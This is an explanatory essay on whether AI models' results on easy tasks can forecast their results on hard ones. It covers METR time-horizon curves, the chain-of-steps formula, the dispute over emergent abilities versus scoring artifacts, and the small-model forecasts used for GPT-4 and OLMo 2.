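# Can competence on easy tasks forecast competence on hard tasks in AI?

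## What it means to forecast hard tasks from easy ones

AI evaluators routinely use results on easy tasks to forecast performance on hard ones. They test systems on tasks that are practical to write, run and mark. Many of the tasks people most want to know about are harder than these. Some would take an expert weeks, and others would do real damage if the system succeeded. Forecasts of how a system or its successor will handle such tasks therefore have to be based on easier ones.

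Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers turn them into assistants, which answer questions, and agents, which use tools such as a web browser or command line to work through tasks on their own.

### Three inferences

The phrase "from easy to hard" covers three different inferences, and arguments about AI progress often switch between them. *Extrapolation across tasks* uses a model's results on easy tasks to predict how the same model will do on harder ones. For example, an evaluator might know that a model solves nine in ten programming problems that take an engineer ten minutes, and want to predict how it would do on a ten-hour job. *Extrapolation across models* uses the test scores of small or early models to predict how a larger or later model will score on the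 same test. In *easy-to-hard generalization*, developers train a model on easy questions, whose right answers are easy to obtain, and check whether it gets better at hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) observes that if it does, existing collections of questions might be enough to improve models beyond their current abilities.

A forecast that gives a date usually needs two assumptions. To predict that agents will manage month-long software projects by a certain year, a forecaster assumes that success falls off with task length in the same way beyond the longest task anyone has tested, and that newer models will keep improving at something like the recent pace. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four growth curves to test results from METR,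 a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. All four matched the past results about equally well. On three of the curves, models reached month-long tasks, on average, between November 2027 and September 2028. On the fourth, which levels off, they almost never did.

### What makes a task hard

Extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones requires a scale of difficulty. There are several, and the most ambitious is the time an expert takes to do the task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) paid skilled professionals to do software tasks and timed them. Picking out which of four files is a shell script took three seconds, writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took eight hours. This scale is useful because it runs from seconds to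 days without a break, and because people can place a task on it before any AI system can do the task. But it is noisy. On a set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the measured difficulty of a task depends a good deal on which expert is timed.

For exam questions, researchers tend to use measures that are easier to obtain, such as the school grade at which pupils meet the question or the number of reasoning steps in the solution. Difficulty can also be measured without human data, as the share of models that fail the question. This share reflects what is hard for models, but it depends on which models were tested. It also cannot rank questions that every model gets wrong, which are often the ones a forecaster cares about.

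These measures disagree, sometimes badly. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty barely correlate with difficulty for models. One reason is that people and models have different strengths. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on chores that behavioural economists give to human subjects. The models got every addition right but struggled to count the zeros in an image, although economists regard addition as demanding and counting zeros as light work. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared models with children. Broadly the same kinds of task were hard for both groups, but within each kind, the two groups agreed only slightly on which items were harder. In mental rotation, for instance, people did better on flat figures, while models did better on three-dimensional ones.

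The kind of work matters as well as its length. In a note on its measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that the tasks models can handle, measured by how long they take humans, are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. A task can also become harder without requiring more ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ten simple additions marked as one question, with credit only if all ten are right. Fewer candidates will pass, though the question requires no more arithmetic skill than a single addition. How much easy tasks can reveal about a hard task depends heavily on whether it is hard in this way or because it requires something the easy tasks did not.

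### From scores to a curve

Educational testing has a standard way of putting candidates and questions on one scale. The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It gives each candidate an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and sets

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

A candidate whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A model that correctly answers 80% of questions at one level has an ability about 1.4 units above that level, so the formula predicts that it will correctly answer 17% of questions three units harder. Kordi and colleagues treated thousands of language models as the candidates and estimated abilities and difficulties together from the models' answers.

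A single number for ability doesn't capture the fact that two models with the same overall score may be good at different questions. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) therefore adds a term for how well a particular model suits a particular question. A forecaster who estimates ability from easy questions assumes that hard questions require the same ability.

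METR's researchers use a close relative of the Rasch model, in which human time takes the place of estimated difficulty. If a task takes an expert time *t*, the logistic success curve gives

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s).

Here *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (METR calls it the 50% time horizon), and *s* is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks lengthen. If a model has an *h* of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, a 15-minute task is a quarter of *h*, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. At 4 hours it is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and at 16 hours it is 1/(1 + 16), about 6%. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, are similar, with 50% success at 59 minutes and 80% at 15 minutes (cited in Ord, 2025, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*).

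If the slope changes to 0.5 and the 50% point stays the same, success on 15-minute tasks drops modestly, to 67%, but success on 16-hour tasks more than triples, to 20%. The forecast for hard tasks therefore depends heavily on the slope, which is hard to estimate precisely from easy tasks.

An evaluator who has only easy tasks is in a worse position still, because the 50% point is then unknown too. Suppose the evaluator knows only that a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks. A slope of 0.5 fits that result, puts the 50% point at 4 hours, and implies 33% success on 16-hour tasks. Slopes of 1 and 2 fit equally well but imply 6% and 0.1%. Adding five-minute tasks gives limited help, because slopes of 1 and 0.5 predict 92% and 87% success on them, and chance alone typically moves the score on a batch of fifty tasks by about four points.

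Stray failures on trivial tasks can also distort the fitted curve. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon in its results, after counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this change could only add successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit stray failures on easy tasks and could drop more steeply on hard ones. METR also found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model, which suggests that the differences between the separate slopes mostly reflect noise.

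The evaluator also cannot safely assume that a slope measured on one kind of work applies to another. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to grade AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. Their result corresponds to a slope of about 0.12 in the formula above. In roughly half of the job families, they could not distinguish the slope from zero.

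### Chains of steps

A simple way to forecast performance on a hard task is to treat it as a sequence of easy steps. If the task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failed step makes the whole task fail, then the chance of finishing is p^n. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 98% right completes it 13% of the time. A one-point error in estimating the per-step success rate can therefore shift the forecast by more than 20 points.

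Ord proposed this formula for METR's software tasks, counting each minute of human working time as a step. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. The table compares the chain formula with the two logistic curves for a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks.

| | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, slope 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
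| Logistic curve, slope 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Chain formula | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% |

The chain formula and the steeper logistic curve differ by four points at 15 minutes, a gap few tests could detect, but by a factor of several thousand at 16 hours.

The evidence on which to prefer is mixed. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, examined 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems that require both mathematics and programming. When they grouped the problems by human solving time, they found moderate support for the chain formula. They also cite a study in which success rates on problems combining several mathematical skills were close to the product of the rates for each skill. The formula has done less well on METR's tasks. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis's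 finding that models do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task proceeds.

That conclusion may go too far, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 0.9 probability of getting through each hour on half of all tasks, and a 0.1 probability on the other half. The chain formula holds exactly for every task. The average success rate is 50% at one hour and 33% at four hours, far above the 6% that the formula would give at four hours if all tasks were of a single kind. By then nearly all the successes come from the easier tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that a logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less is always compatible with either a constant or a rising failure rate within each task. Running each task several times can help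 to separate the possibilities, since the model will tend to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others if they differ in this way. The average curve alone may not describe any individual task. In this example, the model has about a two in three chance of completing an easier four-hour task and almost no chance of completing a harder one.

### Floors, ceilings and scaling laws

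Extrapolating across models requires a few terms. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Loss* is a language model's average prediction error, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates loss, or a test score, to a model's size, data or training compute. Loss usually falls smoothly as these grow. Test scores may not improve as smoothly, because a test stops registering change at the bottom and top of its scale.

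At the *floor*, every model scores near zero or at the level of guessing, and the scores show no trend. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a fifty-question test about 95% of the time, and a model that succeeds ten times as often will still score zero about 60% of the time. So models can improve without their scores showing it. A test reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. METR's set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, was close to saturation by early 2026.

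Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that projecting past trends works reasonably well for tasks that AI systems can already do a little, and badly for tasks they cannot do at all. As an example, Erdil cites a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and could not do, which omits question answering, programming and mathematics. For tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, Erdil prefers to reason from the computing power and data that a human brain needs to learn them. This gives forecasters an estimate, though a very wide one.

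### What an early warning has to do

An inaccurate forecast can still be useful as a warning, but it has to come early enough for someone to act, miss few of the dangerous cases, and raise so few false alarms that people continue to take it seriously. AI developers are the most obvious users. Many have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities, as Kwa and colleagues note, and safeguards take time to build. Governments need longer notice because laws and institutions change slowly.

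The three demands conflict, and the slope determines how much. Suppose the danger begins when a model can do half of all 16-hour tasks, but evaluators can run only one-hour tasks and raise the alarm at 90% success. If the slope is 1, a model reaches 90% when its 50% point is 9 hours, before the danger begins. If the slope is 0.5, it reaches 90% only when its 50% point is 81 hours, long after the danger began. An alarm at 75% would catch both cases early, at 3 hours and 9 hours, but it would also go off for models that never come near the danger point. A company that has delayed a product because of a false alarm may well ignore the next one.

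Slope also determines how suddenly change comes for people whose work consists of tasks of a given length. If the slope is 1, the model's 50% point has to grow 81-fold, or a little over six doublings, for success on those tasks to rise from 10% to 90%. If the slope is 2, it has to grow only ninefold, or about three doublings. Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a crashing wave and the flat one a rising tide. They think the flat curve they found gives governments several years to adapt.

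## Arithmetic in early language models and the dispute over sudden jumps

In 2020 OpenAI published test results for eight language models of the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest is the one people usually mean by GPT-3. The tests included ten kinds of arithmetic problem, and each prompt gave the model a few solved examples before the new problem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports a large jump in the arithmetic scores between the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, and the largest.

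The largest model's scores also fell quickly as the numbers got longer. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), it got every two-digit addition right, but only 80.4% of three-digit additions, 25.5% of four-digit ones and 9.3% of five-digit ones. The three-digit score alone would have been a poor basis for forecasting the longer sums. If each digit of the answer is an independent step, 80.4% implies 93% accuracy per digit, which predicts 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit ones. The actual scores imply per-digit accuracies of about 71% and 62%, so the model had more digits to get right in longer sums and was also less accurate on each one. (This ignores the extra leading digit that some sums have, which has only a small effect.)

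The dispute that followed was mostly about the other inference, from small models to large ones.

### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of results like the arithmetic jump. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they conclude that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In practice they looked for scores that stay near chance until models reach a certain size and then rise well above chance.

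The first example from Wei and colleagues is an arithmetic test in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. The arithmetic test mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. LaMDA, a family of Google models, scored close to zero until about 10^23 FLOP, with 68 billion parameters. On four- and five-digit sums, Wei and colleagues say the ability starts with the full-size GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI had tested no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the larger model took nearly 14 times as much compute to train, so the results don't show how gradual the rise was in between.

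The compute at which an ability appears also varies between model families. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance, while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model did not, even though those two were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and design changes as possible reasons.

One of their cases shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from chance-level scores. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google later scored above chance without that change, by training a 540-billion-parameter PaLM model with eight times the compute used for GPT-3.

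Arithmetic is a less typical example of sudden jumps than its fame suggests. When Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-bench tasks by how performance changed with scale, a relatively small share of the arithmetic and mathematics tasks showed jumps, and several simple arithmetic tasks improved smoothly. Still, the broader pattern worried people who had to plan for new models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes it as predictable loss combined with unpredictable specific capabilities. Developers were encouraged to build larger models because they could be confident that these would be better overall, but they did not know what the models would be able to do.

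### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, all at Stanford University, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument starts from scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters *N*, for example as

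loss = (N/c)^α, with α negative.

The model's probability of producing the right token is then p = e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. Suppose the right answer is *n* tokens long and the scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the tokens are independent, the expected score is p^n, the chain formula with tokens as the steps. Token edit distance is a more lenient measure that counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. Its average is roughly n(1 − p), so it falls linearly as *p* rises.

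For a five-token answer, the two rules give the following results.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Average token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 90% to 99% adds 36 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 20% to 50% adds only 3, which would look like a nearly flat line close to zero on a graph.

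The same formula can be applied to models of different sizes. Suppose that loss per token is 1.6 in the smallest model and halves with every tenfold increase in parameters. The first five models then get 20%, 45%, 67%, 82% and 90% of tokens right, and their exact-match scores on five-token answers are 0.03%, 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. On a test of 50 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the next would do so about 40% of the time. A researcher who tested only the first, second and fifth models would see two scores at or near zero and then a leap to about 60%, even though loss fell smoothly with size. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore say that small test sets and too few large models can contribute to apparent jumps, as well as the scoring rule.

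Single-token answers can also produce jumps if the scoring rule has a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a model's underlying score rises slowly with size but the test records only whether that score exceeds a fixed value. Multiple-choice marking works this way, since a model gets credit only when it ranks the right option first.

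### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's paid service on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five tokens, scores showed the familiar jump under exact match but improved steadily when the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance. They then returned to exact match with many more test problems and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

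This is good evidence about arithmetic, though the remedy of adding test problems works unusually well there. An evaluator needs roughly 10,000 problems to measure a success rate of one in a thousand to within about a third of its value. A computer can write and mark that many sums in moments, which nobody can do for software projects that take a week.

Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-bench. If jumps reflect changes in the models, they should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. Of the 39 rules that BIG-bench's contributors preferred, at most five produced jumps. Two of those, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had catalogued by hand. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two rules were used, because two very common rules would account for many of the jumps in any case. Schaeffer and colleagues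 also ran a more direct check on the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice marking, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In a family of small networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but they don't show how many of the jumps in language models arose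 this way.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. They warned that exact match can disguise gradual improvement, but they judged the explanation incomplete, partly because jumps remained when they used BLEU and ROUGE, scoring rules that give partial credit for matching stretches of text. Schaeffer and colleagues answered with simulations in which both rules, despite giving partial credit, also respond sharply to small changes in the error rate per token.

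Schaeffer stated the claim more strongly in public than in the paper. He told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper says that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Quanta Magazine reported in February 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

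### Smooth in hindsight

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic results using token edit distance, a measure they chose after the largest model's scores were known, so the rescoring was not a forecast. To make a forecast, someone would have had to choose the measure using only the smaller models, extend its curve to 175 billion parameters, and convert the result into a share of correct sums.

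Data for such a forecast existed by 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reported that the loss on correct arithmetic answers improved smoothly with model size. The paper also describes "phases of learning" on questions asking for the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave neither name any significant probability. Larger models treated both as questions about presidents but favoured George Washington for each, and only the largest answered both correctly. The loss on the correct answers improved smoothly throughout, even though the kind of mistake changed.

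Wei and colleagues had the same difficulty with six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA models showed jumps. The loss on the right answer improved even among models whose scores were at the floor, but the researchers could not predict from this improvement the model size at which scores would rise. On the three tasks that required a written answer, including one form of arithmetic, the loss curve also bent at about the size where scores began to rise sharply, so a forecaster could not have extended even this continuous measure with confidence.

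Turning a per-token measure into a score for whole answers adds another source of error, because the formula treats the tokens of an answer as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. For instance, one wrong carry may make several digits wrong. Partial credit can also reward a different skill. A model that rounds both numbers to the nearest thousand will often get the first digit of a four-digit sum right, which improves its edit distance, without having learned to add.

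Often the whole answer is what matters. A bank has no use for a total with four of its five digits right, and a computer program with one wrong character may not run at all. A jump in exact-match scores can therefore accurately show when a model becomes useful, or dangerous, even if the underlying skill grew gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best scoring rule depends on what people care about. Their argument is useful for early warning because it gives evaluators a reason to watch a finer measure before the scores that matter begin to rise. Two later groups found reasons to doubt that any finer measure gives enough warning.

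### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of model size, since models of the same size can differ a great deal when one has trained on far more text. The researchers, at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 models on a single mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tests, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size.

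On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were harder: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese; GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems in English; and a Chinese version of GSM8K. On these, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Another 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, never scored above the level of guessing on these four tests.

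Du and colleagues then checked whether the scoring rule caused the bend. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the bend stayed in the same place. They also used the Brier score, the measure that had removed LaMDA's jumps. It improved before the threshold, but they point out that a model can improve its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. On a four-option question, a model that gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that gives 100% to one option at random averages 1.5, so it can halve its score by becoming less sure of its guesses. Before the threshold, none of the models did better than the 0.75 that comes from giving every option equal probability.

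That is a serious objection to one of the mirage paper's tests, since Wei and colleagues had also noticed that larger models gave less extreme probabilities. But it does not apply to the rescored sums. Du and colleagues used the continuous measures only on the two multiple-choice exams, so they did not check whether the bend on the word problems would remain under continuous scoring.

They propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This brings order to the results but gives forecasters limited help, because nobody could have known the threshold of 2.2 before some model had passed it. The threshold also applies only to their mixture of training text and their way of dividing text into tokens, because losses from different mixtures are not directly comparable. More encouragingly, scores rose gradually beyond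 the threshold, so the first model to score clearly above the baseline could have served as a warning that more improvement was coming.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Developers usually train one model at each size, so each point on a scaling curve usually represents a single training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. For their main experiment, they trained 200 small models at each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits.

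At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had largely failed to. As the models got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the average score and the share of runs that succeeded rose much more smoothly. Although the probability of learning the skill grew gradually, any single series of models could show a jump at almost any point in the range. Suppose the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A developer who trains one model at each size might well see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size. Another developer using the same method might, by chance, find it in the smallest model.

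Exact match could create such a split. On a 40-token answer, runs with 99% and 95% accuracy per token would score 67% and 13%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously. The runs still fell into two groups. Worst-token loss has no threshold that could have produced the split, though it is a strict measure, and an average over tokens might have separated the groups less clearly.

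The one abrupt change came early. No model with a single layer of processing could add the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made it, even though such models were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on. Perfect accuracy on the easier sums was therefore no evidence of any ability on the harder ones. Some runs began to succeed once the models had three layers, well before the size at which most runs did. This suggests that developers could get earlier warning by training many small models and looking for the rare successes. Doing so is cheap for models that train in a few hours, but far too expensive at the sizes where developers most need the warning.

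To test a more realistic setting, Zhao and colleagues took two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset their final layers at random in 80 different ways, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, runs of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All runs of a model three times as large scored around that level or above. The low group mostly failed to answer in the required format, so the result reflects knowledge less than it reflects instruction following. The runs also split when measured by their loss on the right answers. In a separate experiment, small models were trained to turn English statements into questions, and most six-layer runs applied the correct rule every time, while a few never did.

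These experiments used models far smaller than GPT-3, and nobody can say whether GPT-3's arithmetic jump was partly luck without training a model of that size many times. But the experiments weaken both original positions. A smoother score does not always remove a jump, and an ability may first appear in a published curve at a model size well above the smallest that could have learned it.

### What each side now accepts

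Researchers who have recently argued for real jumps largely accept the criticism of exact match, and look for jumps in measures that have no threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) calls that criticism foundational and reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. These measure style more than ability, and a sudden change during one model's training does not show that results will also jump as models get larger. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) comes closer to the original dispute, because it finds that the probability of the correct token rises sharply both during training and across model sizes. The timing is random even within a run. Altering a small set of the model's internal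 components could also bring out an ability before it appeared naturally.

Sharp changes like these are compatible with smooth scaling laws, because overall loss is an average over many tasks. If one task makes up 0.25% of the training text, a drop of 2 in the loss on that task lowers the overall loss by only 0.005. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the losses on individual tokens predict test scores better than the average loss does. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, mixed new tasks into the training text of models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones. Experiments with simpler networks suggested why. Small networks learned a little from each example of a rare task but lost it while training on common tasks, whereas larger networks kept it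 until the next example. The small networks could represent the rare tasks, but competition from common tasks during training kept them from learning them.

The sceptics first conceded in the mirage paper that some abilities may really appear abruptly, while others only seem to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, largely agrees. It attributes some of the reported jumps to the choice of scoring rule, but notes that researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal representations. It says researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

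In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) forecast test scores quite well with a smooth curve, −log(accuracy) = A/C^α, where *C* is training compute and *A* and *α* are constants for each test. The curve has the same shape as the mirage argument's formula, in which −log(exact match) equals *n* times a loss that falls as a power law. Fitted to smaller models, it predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within about 2 points on average across 12 tests, and to within 5.6 points on GSM8K, which uses exact match. But Krajewski and colleagues left out every model that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because such scores were too noisy. On the BIG-bench arithmetic test, that rule would probably have left a forecaster in 2020 with one usable model below GPT-3's full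 size, and fitting the curve takes at least two.

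## Forecasting a large model's test scores from smaller models

Researchers found the smooth curve behind GPT-3's arithmetic only after they had seen the largest model's scores. OpenAI, by contrast, used much smaller models to predict how well GPT-4 would write computer programs, and recorded the predictions before training had finished. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method and the outcome.

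OpenAI had a practical reason to forecast. A training run of that size costs too much to repeat with different settings, so its engineers needed small runs to tell them whether the large one was on course. They began with loss. They trained a series of smaller models in the same way as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted the curve

loss = aC^b + c.

Here *C* is training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI measured loss on its own program code, which it had kept out of the training text. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss very closely.

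### The HumanEval forecast

A loss figure tells people little about what a model can do, so OpenAI also made a forecast for HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems. The model writes a Python function for each problem, and a computer checks whether it works. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted the curve

average of −log(pass rate) = α/C^k,

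where *α* and *k* are positive constants. It is almost the same curve as the one that Krajewski and colleagues later used, except that OpenAI took the logarithm for each problem before averaging, while they took the logarithm of the average score.

On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large as a rise from 10% to 100%, so forecasters can see progress among small models even when their pass rates are very low. But very low pass rates take many attempts to measure, and a pass rate of zero can't be used because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore limited the fit to problems that every model in the series had solved at least once.

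OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models had done on them, and predicted GPT-4's performance on each bucket separately. For the third-easiest bucket, the only one the report plots, it predicted GPT-4's result very accurately from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Its predictions for most of the other buckets were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest bucket.

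OpenAI does not explain that miss. One possible cause is that the curve approaches a perfect score as compute grows, whereas real tests contain faulty questions. For this reason, Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their curve with a lower ceiling. The logarithm also magnifies small errors on easy problems. If a model passes 95% of the time instead of a predicted 98%, the error is only three points, but −log(pass rate) is 2.5 times as large as predicted.

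The forecast curve was for the average log pass rate, which does not determine a model's score. If one model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and another solves them 90% and 10% of the time, their average log pass rates are identical, but their expected scores are 30% and 50%. Predicting the curve was therefore not the same as predicting the 67% that GPT-4 scored on the whole test.

It also left out the hardest problems, which would matter most to someone looking for new abilities. OpenAI supposed that the same law held for them, but could not reliably measure small models' progress on them. The report's results on 45 hard problems from Leetcode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, illustrate the difficulty. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4 solved three, so a forecaster with only the earlier score would have had nothing to extrapolate. OpenAI acknowledged that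 some abilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of hindsight neglect, a task on which scores fell as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy

OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders could not repeat the forecast. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried something similar with two models whose details are public, the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. To forecast these models' scores, they trained a "ladder" of 16 smaller models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on four different amounts of text. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two target models. The ladder model that used the most compute took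 about 1/80 as much as the smaller target and 1/200 as much as the larger one.

The forecast has two steps. The first predicts *task loss*, the average penalty that a model pays for the text of the right answer after reading the question. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, the formula is

task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The second step turns task loss *L* into accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

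accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

When loss is high, the curve is flat at *b*, near the level of guessing. Accuracy climbs as loss falls past *L₀* and then levels off. Bhagia and colleagues estimated all the constants separately for each test. Besides changing earlier than accuracy, task loss provides more data, because models of different sizes lie on the same curve in the second step. The researchers could therefore fit that curve to about 1,400 snapshots of the ladder models, most of them from partway through training.

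They applied the method to eight multiple-choice tests of common sense, school science and general knowledge. The table shows the results for the larger target model.

| Test | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| PIQA | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| HellaSwag | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9% | 48.6% |
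| ARC-Easy | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7% | 63.8% |

On the first four tests, the errors for both targets were about 2 points or less, which is a good result for 1% of the compute. On the two ARC tests, which use school science questions, the predictions were 8 to 11 points too low. Both steps contributed to this error. On ARC-Challenge, the first step overestimated the larger model's task loss by 9%, and the second step would have underestimated its accuracy by 5.5% even with the right loss. Underestimates are the worrying errors for early warning, because the model turns out to be more capable than the forecaster expected.

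The researchers tried to tell in advance which forecasts to trust by measuring how much the loss of their largest ladder model fluctuated over its last ten snapshots. Across ten tests, this fluctuation correlated at 0.82 with the error in the second step for the smaller target. But most of the correlation comes from one test, Winogrande, which had both the largest fluctuation and by far the largest error. Among the other nine, the correlation is only about 0.3.

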